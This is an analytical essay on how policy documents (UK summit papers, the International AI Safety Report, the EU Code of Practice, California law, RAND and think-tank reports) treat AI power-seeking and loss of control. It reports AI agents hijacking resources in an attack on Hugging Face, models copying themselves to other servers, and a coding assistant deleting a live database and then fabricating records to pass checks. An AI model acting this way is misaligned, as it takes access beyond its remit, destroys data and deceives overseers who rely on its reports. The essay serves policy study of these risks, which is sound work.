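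The treatment of a well-known public statement changed more. Several hundred AI researchers and other signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2024 report noted that they had done so "without explicitly referring to loss of control", while the 2025 report said that loss of control "was among the concerns" that led people to sign. This is probably true of many signatories, but the statement itself is not evidence for it, and the earlier caveat was worth keeping.

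In other respects, the interim report gave dissent a more distinct place. Its contents list includes a page headed "Differing views", which has no counterpart in the 2025 contents list. The interim report called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious" and said that scientists' opinions could not replace research. However, it could have represented the sceptics better. For the view that there had been little progress towards the feared kind of AI, it cited two works, one of which was Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. That paper is weak evidence about later progress because it dates from 2018, five years before GPT-4.

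The 2025 report does more to explain why experts disagree. The likelihood of losing control within a given period depends on future capabilities and on whether systems would use them, and the evidence on both is mixed. This explanation is more useful to policymakers than a list of camps because it indicates which new findings should change people's minds. Faster progress would be evidence about future capabilities, and propensity tests would help show whether systems would use them.

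### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

Other international assessments also address loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, July 2026) has a section of about a page on "Loss-of-control risk assessment", alongside sections on evaluating systems and predicting their effects on society. The heading shows that the subject had become a research priority in its own right, but not that the contributors expect AI systems to seek power, because people can lose control of AI in other ways.

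The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 presents itself as a complement to assessments like the panel's, which also consider human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. A UN assessment with that broad a scope could discuss "power" at length and mean the power of companies and governments rather than that of AI systems.

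## National AI strategies and government reports

A national AI strategy commits the government that issues it, but governments also publish documents they do not endorse, such as discussion papers, advice from commissions and summaries of meetings they hosted. People often quote all of these as the government's view. The distinction matters for power-seeking because the British government has stated a worry about advanced AI as its own view but published an explanation of it only in a document it does not endorse.

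### Two documents from 2021

The UK's *National AI Strategy* is a statement of government policy. The Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport presented it to Parliament in September 2021 as a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Its three main themes are investment, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation. Two short passages concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

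The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy warns about hype before it discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), noting that promised breakthroughs have remained "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. The government grants that AGI may seem like science fiction, but adds that concern about AI safety and "non-human-aligned systems" is not confined to the fringes of the field. It takes "the firm stance" that Britain must watch how the technology develops, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer AI in a peaceful, human-aligned direction. About forty pages later, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the "unforeseeable changes" that would follow.

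Neither passage explains what a non-aligned system would do or why that would be dangerous. The argument for power-seeking tries to predict something about such a system without knowing its goals, so a government that relied on it could have said more than "unforeseeable". The passages come closest to describing a system with its own aims in a remark that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up". That phrase suggests a machine becoming conscious, but neither the theorem by Turner and colleagues nor Carlsmith's argument requires consciousness.

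The notes to the online version of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* list three sources for the AGI passage: a 2016 article in *Technology Review*, Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and a paper on the ethics of AI by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Russell's book contains the instrumental argument, which it illustrates with a coffee-fetching robot, but the government cites the book only to show that the concern is not a fringe one, and a book by a leading AI researcher is good enough evidence for that.

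In saying that it "takes seriously" the risk, the government promises attention but doesn't estimate how likely the risk is. The Office for AI, then the government's AI policy team, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term safety and risks. The government would also set up horizon-scanning, and would work with defence, national security and researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary at the front describes this last action as finding out what the public sector can do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks", which adds the aim of advancing AI. These actions commit the government to finding out more and place no duty on any developer. They would apply equally if misaligned AGI were dangerous for a reason unrelated to power.

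The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had published *The Final Report* six months earlier. The commission's mandate was to advise the President and Congress on AI and the country's security and defence needs, so the report is advice to the American government rather than a statement by it. The commissioners approved the report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

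The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) described its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) as a strategy for winning the artificial intelligence era, so its main concern was American power. The report opens with chapters on emerging threats, future defence, warfare and autonomous weapons. A later chapter, "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems", has a much broader subject than power-seeking, since a system can lose people's confidence simply by making mistakes. The chapter titles indicate which dangers the commission thought deserved a chapter, though the text may discuss power-seeking somewhere within them.

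### "Loss of control" as a summit topic

Before the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government's science and technology department published an introduction to the event. *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) set out two areas of focus for "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The first was misuse, such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems. The second was "loss of control risks", which the department connected with advanced AI that "we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions".

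Unlike the misuse entry, the loss-of-control entry does not specify who might do what, and the only party it describes as seeking anything is "we". A delegate could agree to discuss loss of control while thinking of a rogue AI system, or merely of software that people had stopped checking.

The UK government also held a session dedicated to the subject. In its *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the third roundtable on 1 November has the heading "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". The government's decision to hold that discussion is evidence of its priorities, but its beliefs cannot be inferred from what participants said there.

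### How the summit's discussion paper makes the case

The fullest British account is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a background paper for the summit that now appears on the government's website as *Frontier AI*. According to its disclaimer, the paper is not a government policy position, and its eight expert reviewers only supplied comments. The reviewers included Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI.

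The introduction slightly qualifies the disclaimer by stating that "the UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed" and that the paper explains why. The government therefore endorses the need for more research, but not the paper's particular arguments for it.

The paper's section on loss of control describes two ways it could happen. In one, people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better, and then find it hard to take control back. This does not require the systems to seek power. As the economy comes to depend on AI, reversing course becomes more expensive, and the process may be difficult to stop even if many people can see what is happening. The paper compares this to climate change.

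The paper supports this possibility with current examples, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. It calls these systems "misaligned", and elsewhere it suggests that a biased model is also a kind of alignment problem. The word "misaligned" in this paper therefore does not necessarily refer to a system that resists people.

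The other possibility is that AI systems "actively seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The paper attributes this worry to "some experts" and immediately adds that it is contested. It says an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the capability to succeed despite countermeasures. Later documents call this disposition propensity, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 organised its discussion around the same distinction between propensity and capability.

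An AI system might be disposed to seek power because someone made it that way. A terrorist might tell a system to preserve itself, for example, or someone who wants AI to replace humanity might design a system to seek power. Such a system would be dangerous, but it would not have inferred on its own that influence is useful.

The drafters also explain how the disposition could arise without any such instruction:

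1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system does not pursue unintended goals. This is "an unsolved technical research problem", and researchers have observed many unintended goals in the laboratory.
2. "Many possible unintended goals would be advanced by reducing human control."
3. Future systems "may consistently take actions that advance their goals".
4. Such a system "might, without human instruction, be disposed" to reduce human control.

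This passage contains the idea of power-seeking by the test used for the other documents, because it presents control as useful for some further goal. It states that usefulness without qualification and appropriately hedges its forecast about behaviour with "may" and "might". Thorstad complains that people slide from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that agents will pursue it, but the wording here lets the reader tell the two claims apart.

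The second step still has the weakness of every argument that counts possible goals, but the paper claims only that reducing human control would help achieve "many" of them. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had made a much stronger claim, about "most reward functions". The paper cites the card on how developers fine-tune models but does not repeat that claim.

The paper's main text never uses the term "power-seeking", though the term appears in an endnote, in the title of Carlsmith's report. Instead, the paper refers to "influence" and "reducing human control". "Influence" covers much of what researchers mean by power, while "reducing human control" is narrower, in the same way as "control-undermining" in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

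The UK government's discussion paper describes early signs of manipulation, cyber offence and autonomous replication, three abilities that an AI system could use against human control. For manipulation, it mentions a companion chatbot user who claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships", and an online study of 1,500 people in which those who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model tended to agree with it afterwards. These examples show that a model can influence people, but not that a model was trying to.

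The cyber passage is closest to the classic account of power-seeking, because it describes how hacking could give an AI system money, computing resources and access to critical infrastructure. According to the paper, the systems of 2023 posed no significant risk of this kind, and AI agents often got stuck in loops. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, that assessment looks more dated than the argument about disposition.

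The section ends by noting that catastrophe would also require AI systems to have some control over, for example, military or financial systems. It calls this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

### What the endnotes support

The drafters cite the seventh chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the claim that reducing human control would help with many goals. They cite *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* and Carlsmith's report for the forecast that a system might therefore be disposed to reduce that control. They don't mention the theorem by Turner and colleagues in either note. These choices are suitable because both works cited for the forecast argue about systems that people might really build. The drafters don't give Carlsmith's estimate of the risk.

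Their evidence for the disagreement among experts is weaker. They write that "many experts" think loss of control very unlikely, and that some consider the subject a distraction from present harms. Their note cites only one article, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. As its title suggests, the article supports the complaint about distraction, but it is a poor source for what many experts think about probabilities. The drafters cite it again for doubts about whether anyone can assess such scenarios. They cite one article about Russell for the opposite view, that loss of control is the default outcome of current AI development.

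They also write that many experts consider loss of control a real possibility, and cite as an example the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which does not explicitly mention loss of control. The same note mentions Geoffrey Hinton's and Bengio's concerns about catastrophic harm from loss of control, which are better evidence.

The document cites the questionnaire study by Perez and colleagues at least three times, under two different first authors, for the finding that models tend to repeat a user's own opinions. Oddly, it omits the study's results on power-seeking. Those results were weak evidence, so leaving them out did the argument little harm, but policymakers received a passage on disposition that cites no experiments on power-seeking, only experiments on unintended goals in general.

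### Power as a goal and as a means

The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote a separate paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, for the summit. The office consulted more than 50 experts for the paper between April and September 2023. The words "Not a statement of government policy" appear beneath the title.

In its discussion of existential risk, the office writes that harm could come from "a misaligned model pursuing dangerous goals, such as gather power". In this example, power is the goal itself. The usual argument about power-seeking is more troubling because it applies even to a system whose goal has nothing to do with power. If the danger were only that a system might have power as a goal, developers could concentrate on not giving it that goal, much as they would avoid giving it the goal of spreading disease.

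The office includes a pathway in which a system pursues the goal people set for it in a way that harms them. It says that for this to become an existential risk, the system would have to be able to avoid being corrected or switched off. It also reports that experts disagree about whether models would develop a goal of avoiding shutdown. The instrumental argument is an answer to that question, but the office does not give it there.

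The clearest statement of the idea in the British papers is in "Unpredictable advanced AI", one of five scenarios the office developed for 2030. In it, open-source developers produce highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s. Given a task, these agents work out their own sub-goals and pursue the task regardless of collateral damage, which includes "hijacking data and compute resources to aid goal completion". Most users try to avoid this side effect, but some have accidents.

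In this scenario, the agents take resources that help them pursue other goals, without being told to. The scenario closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face, which happened nearly three years after the office wrote it. The main difference is that the scenario's agents came from open-source developers, while those in the attack were running inside a leading company's own tests. The office deserves credit for imagining the right mechanism, but it was not forecasting the attack, since it states that its scenarios are not predictions.

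The other scenarios focus on different problems. One describes rising unemployment caused by systems that many users consider technically safe, another describes widespread fraud and misuse, and in a third, AI falls short of expectations. In the scenario where a company claims to have built AGI, researchers worry that the system could hide things from its evaluators and run its own training. One policy problem listed for that scenario is that "a huge amount of power sits with private companies", where "power" has its ordinary political meaning.

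The office finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if people misuse it or fail to align or control it. This is a weak claim, because it is hard to rule out anything about technology that doesn't exist yet. The office adds that many experts consider such a threat highly unlikely. It also warns that many of those who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in it. The main discussion paper does not give this warning about its own experts.

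The office asks whether capabilities such as evading shutdown would appear only if people designed them, or could emerge unplanned. The answer could matter to a regulator because, as the office observes, traditional prohibitions deal less well with capabilities that emerge than with those people design. The theory of power-seeking implies that the *tendency* to evade shutdown, as distinct from the ability, could also emerge without anyone designing it. If so, a ban on building systems that resist shutdown would not be enough, and somebody would have to test for the behaviour.

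### What the government vouched for

The table gives the wording used in the British documents and the standing of each one. The entries for the strategy and the introduction describe their passages on AGI and loss of control.

| Date | Author and standing | Term or idea | Source cited for it | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | UK government, national strategy: its own policy | "Non-aligned" AGI, with no account of what it would do | *Technology Review*, Russell, GCHQ | The government takes the risk "seriously" but gives no probability |
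| 2023 | *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*: the government's own choice of topics | "Loss of control risks" | None | Risks "could emerge" |
| October 2023 | UK government, discussion paper: not policy | Systems that "seek to increase their own influence" | Bostrom, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Carlsmith | "May", "might", "contested", "hotly disputed" |
| October 2023 | UK government, annex by the Government Office for Science: not policy | Gathering power as a goal; hijacking resources as a means, in a scenario | None at either point | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat; scenarios are not predictions |

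The two documents that give reasons why an AI system might work against people carry disclaimers, and the two that speak for the British government give no such reasons. As of October 2023, the claim that AI might seek influence was therefore tentative and was not the government's stated view.

The pattern may have arisen because civil servants wanted to set out a disputed argument without asking ministers to defend it, or because ministers saw no need to take a view on the mechanism. Such disclaimers are also common in discussion papers on any subject. On its web page for the papers, the UK government repeats that the discussion paper "does not represent government policy", and says in the next paragraph that a shared understanding of the risks is essential. It lists loss of control among these risks, along with misuse and social harms.

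The discussion paper's recommendation does not depend on its passage about AI systems seeking influence, because it concludes that the risks need more research "regardless of likelihood". The annex also lists measures that governments or developers could consider, including limits on the tools a model can use, tripwires that shut a system down if it misbehaves, mandatory reporting of large training runs, and safety assessments that cover containment and shutdown. The office warns that experts disagree about whether the technical measures are feasible. Most of the measures listed would also be useful against misuse or ordinary malfunction.

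### The term in China

"Loss of control", a broader concept than "power-seeking", has also spread more widely. Huang and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, write that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 explicitly includes measuring and reducing loss of control, as does European and Californian legislation. They do not claim that the framework adopts any theory of why control might fail.

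They use "power-seeking" for their own research and define it as an "instrumental sub-goal", which a system adopts to do its assigned task better. This definition is more precise than the British annex's "dangerous goals, such as gather power", although one of their two question sets also treats power as an end in itself. A government could require developers to measure loss of control without settling whether systems seek power as a means or as an end.

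## The EU Code of Practice and other legal texts

The term "power-seeking" appears in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks "including their sources", report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it does not specify how. The Code's chapter on safety and security, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out one way to do this in ten commitments.

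Independent experts wrote the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 as a "voluntary tool". A company that does not sign it must still comply with Article 55 by other means. For companies that do sign, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

### The wording in four versions

The experts first published three drafts, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin shows that the first draft already listed "power-seeking" among the sources of risk, along with "goal-pursuing" and resistance to goal modification. DLA Piper (2024) reports that the draft included "loss of control" as a type of systemic risk.

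The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept "power-seeking" in its list of model propensities, which signatories would have to consider when analysing risks. It renamed one risk "loss of human oversight" and defined it without mentioning power-seeking. The examples it gave were evading oversight, a tendency to "deceive", and the ability to automate AI research.

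The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed the name back to "loss of control" because stakeholders had found it clearer. It also greatly expanded the definition, adding self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to goal modification, among other things. Power-seeking appeared next to resistance to goal modification in the list of propensities, but it was not in the definition.

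The drafters added "power-seeking behaviour" to the definition in the final version.

| Version | Entry in the list of propensities | Loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification and "power-seeking" | Listed as "loss of control" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The same three | "Loss of human oversight", defined without power-seeking |
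| Third draft, March 2025 | "Goal-pursuing", *harmful* resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking" | "Loss of control", defined without power-seeking |
| Final Code, July 2025 | As in the third draft | "Loss of control", which may emerge from several things including "power-seeking behaviour" |

The second and third drafts have notes explaining the main changes to the list of risks. The final list has no such note, so readers cannot tell from the published text who wanted the addition or why.

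The list of propensities puts quotation marks around "power-seeking", "hallucinate" and "colluding". All three describe a machine in human terms, so the marks may only be a warning not to take the words literally, rather than a sign that the drafters had doubts about power-seeking. The second draft also had marks around "deceive", but by the third draft the drafters had removed them and defined deception in the glossary. They eventually removed the marks from power-seeking in one of the two places it appears, but never defined it in the glossary.

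The third draft added the word "harmful", which applies only to resistance to goal modification. The addition is sensible because some resistance is useful, as when Claude Opus 4.6 identified a possible trick in the test by Azarm and colleagues. Some power-seeking could also be useful, since a model may need more access to do its job, but the drafters did not qualify that term.

The final Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is much broader than the definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which required that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the Code's definition, a company that could not reliably stop its model for one weekend might have lost control of it, even if it regained that ability on Monday.

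### What a signatory has to do

Suppose that a company has signed the Code and is about to release a model that can manage other firms' cloud servers. It has to complete these steps before the release:

1. **Identify the risk.** The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company cannot skip loss of control because it considers the idea far-fetched. It must also look for further systemic risks of its own.
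2. **Build scenarios.** The company describes how the risk could materialise. In one scenario, the model might rent extra servers to finish a job faster and then hide them from the staff who would shut them down.
3. **Analyse the risk.** The company gathers outside evidence, for example from research papers and incident databases, and runs "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. It models the paths to harm, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. A rating such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.
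4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and go through the process again.
5. **Report.** The company sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying its decision. The report includes all the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

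After release, the company has to monitor the model, give independent evaluators access to it, and update its report if the model's propensities change materially. The public may see only a summary of the report, and only if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### How much depends on the term

The company would still have to take all five steps if "power-seeking behaviour" were deleted from the definition of loss of control, because loss of control is itself on the list and its other possible causes, such as misalignment and deception, would remain. None of the ten commitments uses the term "power-seeking behaviour" or specifies a test for it.

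The mention of power-seeking in the Code's list of propensities, where the term is in quotation marks, may have more legal effect than the one in the definition of loss of control, where it is not. Signatories must draw on the list when looking for systemic risks beyond the four named ones. The list begins with "include", and the glossary defines "including" and other forms of the word as introducing "the minimum required by the term". Read literally, this means signatories have to consider power-seeking as a possible source of those other risks. The definition of loss of control states only that such risks "may emerge from" power-seeking behaviour.

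The term matters least in deciding whether to release a model. The Code requires companies to define their risk tiers for loss of control "in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally" take propensities into account. A company could therefore base its limit on whether a model can evade oversight, without measuring whether it tends to do so. Most of the companies' own safety frameworks also set their thresholds by capability. The AI Act likewise defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models.

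Ability is easier to test than tendency, which is a good reason for this choice. But ability is a less useful guide once most leading models have it, because the remaining question is which of them would use it.

Two other provisions could give power-seeking more weight. The safety margin has to allow for uncertainty about the sources of a risk, and the Code lists power-seeking as a source. Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control only "weakly plausible". Under the Code, such weak evidence is a reason for a wider margin, and a company could not use it to justify ignoring the risk. The Code leaves it to the company to justify how much wider the margin should be.

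The missing definition causes more trouble in practice. One company might measure power-seeking with a questionnaire, and another by counting the unneeded permissions a model takes. Both could report a rate of "power-seeking", but the AI Office would have no basis for comparing them. A company could also classify taking permissions as reward hacking, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, and report no power-seeking.

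The standard for evaluations limits this freedom somewhat. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, so a questionnaire that would have been acceptable in 2023 may no longer be enough now that researchers have tested models on real operating systems. The glossary also lists ways to show that an evaluation is sound, including controlling for confounding variables, varying the strength of prompts, and documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. These address several of Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms of experiments on scheming. They are only examples, though, and a company may use other methods.

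### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and full enforcement began a year later, according to a timeline by the law firm BCLP. The Act now lets the Commission demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Akin's *EU AI Act in Action* (2024) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of a company's global annual turnover.

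The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that never mentioned power-seeking in its report would not be liable for that alone. The omission could be evidence that it had not assessed loss of control properly, but the Commission would then have to argue about a term with no agreed meaning. It would probably find it easier to point to a missing evaluation or an unjustified risk tier.

The Code's rules on incidents also apply regardless of a model's motives. If a signatory's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day rule whether the agents were seeking power, a passing score or information about the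 scorer. Their motives would become relevant later, because the company must also analyse the root cause and describe what contributed to the model's actions.

### Did the term come from the scientific report?

The interim International Scientific Report of May 2024 said that AI agents could tend to "seek power". The first draft of the Code, published six months later, included the term "power-seeking". Bengio chaired both the report and one of the Code's four working groups, so the term may have come from the report.

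The drafters did use the interim report when they chose their systemic risks. The European Commission's second draft lists the considerations behind that choice, including whether a risk was "sufficiently recognised in major international frameworks and guidance". Its four examples of such documents were the interim report, a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, an interim report by a United Nations advisory body, and a paper by the OECD.

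This is good evidence that the report helped to justify including loss of control, but much weaker evidence about power-seeking. The drafters applied the test of recognition to risks. They listed power-seeking separately, as a source of risk, and gave no test for choosing sources. They also considered whether existing work, including by AI companies, had shown that aspects of a risk could be assessed, so the companies' own tests may have influenced the list of risks as much as the report did.

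The Code's wording does not show which source its drafters used. The interim report's examples of seeking power began with accumulating resources, whereas the Code groups the term with pursuing goals and resisting changes to them. The Code's grouping is closer to OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 system card, which covered all three ideas within a few sentences. But these ideas had appeared together in research since Omohundro's 2008 paper, so the drafters could have taken them from almost anywhere in that literature.

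The scientific report's influence is clearer elsewhere in the Code. The report's full edition of January 2025 defined "scheming" as identifying ways to achieve goals that involve evading oversight. Two months later, the European Commission's third draft defined "deception" as including "ways to achieve goals that involve evading oversight". The drafters very likely copied the phrase. They also cited the report in the glossary for its definitions of open-weight and fully open models. They took no definition of power-seeking from it, perhaps because it did not have one.

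Bengio and Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair in his working group, both worked on the scientific report and the Code. But their group was responsible for technical ways of reducing risk, while Samwald's group, on risk assessment, dealt with a subject closer to the list of risks and their sources. The drafters also received 427 submissions before the first draft and 354 responses to it, and any of the contributors could have proposed or defended the term. The submissions and the working groups' records might show who did.

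The drafters removed the test of recognition from the third draft, explaining that such practical considerations could change and might depend on a company's circumstances. The final Code refers only to "international approaches", so readers can no longer see that the scientific report played a part. Nor do they see the report's reservations, such as its point that developers influence a system's goals. Such reservations do not usually appear in a list of things to check, but a reader who has only the list might assume that the science was settled.

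### The AI Act's own wording and California's law

The concern about control was in EU law before the Code and the scientific report. Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the Code cites in its list of risks, mentions unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report came out. The Code's drafters therefore did not need the report to include loss of control, although it gave them further support. A recital helps to interpret a law but does not impose duties by itself, so the Code gives companies much more guidance on what to assess.

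Lawmakers in the United States have also addressed loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, lists three legal frameworks that cover it and place obligations on developers: the EU's Code, California's Senate Bill 53, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one in which a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. One way this can happen is that a model evades the control of its developer or user. The law also counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

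These definitions cover a model's actions but not the reasons for them. The legal result would be the same whether a model evaded control because its reasoning favored freedom from interference as a useful means or because of a confused instruction. This makes the Californian definition easier to apply than the EU's list of propensities, since a regulator can examine logs for evidence of evasion but cannot observe a motive. But the EU's list directs attention to warning signs before anything has gone wrong.

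California's law also does not treat deception as a reportable incident when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Requiring laboratories to report every such case would discourage testing.

### The definition returns to research

By December 2025, researchers were quoting the Code's definition. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which applies safety engineering methods to the problem, quotes it accurately. A legal text is a reasonable source for a definition that companies have to work with.

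The Code is a poor source of evidence that power-seeking causes loss of control. Its drafters cited no study for the items in their definition, and they wrote only that loss of control "may" emerge from them. The items are a list that experts drew up for companies to check. Some of those experts also worked on the scientific report, so the two documents are not fully independent sources, though they may appear to be when a paper cites both.

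## Think-tank reports and how policy readers took the claim

Officials who have to form a view on AI risk may never read the theorem, the GPT-4 system card or the EU's Code. Think tanks and law firms write shorter accounts for them, choosing which terms to keep and how certain to sound. Some also describe how policymakers have reacted to the subject.

### A warning system for loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes the idea of power-seeking but never uses the term. The report, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works on technology and national security, says that superintelligent systems "could" pursue self-preservation and resources as a means to an end, whatever their ultimate goals, and that this could conflict with human survival even if the ultimate goal seemed harmless.

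That explanation has no citation. The sentence before it cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but for the point that greater intelligence does not guarantee good values. They later describe "influence-seeking" behaviour, citing a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano. They cite neither Carlsmith nor the theorem by Turner and colleagues.

The report expresses different levels of confidence about loss of control. It defines the term as a "hypothetical state" in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The introduction calls it "not a speculative concern but an established engineering challenge", because operators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have sometimes been unable to stop a complex system in time. The next page states that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist". The last two claims are compatible if the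 introduction is describing complex machines in general and the next page only AI. But the comparison with other machines supports only a worry about malfunction, not the claim that AI would seek power.

They propose that governments and companies borrow a method from Cold War intelligence work called indications and warning. An indicator is something to watch for, such as a build-up of military equipment, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. They list seven indicators for AI:

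- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation)
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

Unauthorised resource acquisition is the closest to power-seeking. It includes gaining extra permissions, using restricted tools and manipulating people into helping. An organisation could detect it from unusual permission requests or network connections, without knowing why the model made them.

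In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have already appeared. They describe eleven kinds of documented behaviour and state which indicators each one shows, but they never assign unauthorised resource acquisition to any of them. Some of their cases might qualify, including one in which models copied themselves to other servers, which they classify as scheming and self-preservation. The attack on Hugging Face, five months after they published, would have been an example of unauthorised resource acquisition.

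The proposed warning levels, which run from 0 to 5, depend on these labels. Two indicators in the same system are a sign of level 3. The description of level 4, "severe", includes three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, as well as widespread incidents. In one of their cases, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. They see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behaviour, so the case already fits much of the description of level 4. They take no position on the current level.

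They call the assistant's behaviour self-preservation because they think it hid the mistake to avoid correction or shutdown. But by their own account the fake records were designed to pass validation checks, and the assistant may have been trying only to pass them. If so, the case involved deception but not self-preservation, and it would have fewer indicators. The number of indicators therefore still depends on guesses about motive, although the system was meant to replace speculation with observation.

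They recommend using the framework to monitor models continuously after release, because one-off tests can miss behaviour that appears later. They leave specific countermeasures to future publications.

### RAND, CSET and the writers who mention power

RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, has published several views on the subject. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) call loss-of-control risks "increasingly plausible". Their summary cites warning signs of "control-undermining capabilities", a term the International AI Safety Report had introduced six months earlier, and gives deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as examples. Self-preservation is an odd item in a list of capabilities, because the concern is whether a model tends to protect itself.

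Somani and colleagues also find no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. They therefore recommend that governments and developers first agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting loss of control. They want developers to rehearse emergency procedures and prepare ways to contain a system, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and track computing resources. They also warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone notices, but this is not a prediction that most systems would seek them.

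Most of these recommendations would make sense even if the theory of power-seeking were wrong. A company needs an emergency plan for an agent it can't stop, whether the agent is malfunctioning or trying to escape.

Other RAND researchers have also recommended preparation. In March 2025, Mitre testified before the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, advised the American government to plan for contingencies including a loss of control and a Chinese technological lead. In a scenario from another RAND publication, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Officials in that situation would have to restore the water before investigating the AI's reasons.

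Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, is more sceptical about the most extreme outcome. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he calls the story of an AI that goes rogue and kills everyone a "sci-fi cliché", and considers pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he and his colleagues concluded that AI could cause human extinction, but that this would be extremely difficult. He still wants better safety measures and risk planning. He doesn't contradict Somani and colleagues, because people could lose control of an AI system without dying out. But a citation of "RAND" on this subject is unclear unless it names the researcher and the outcome.

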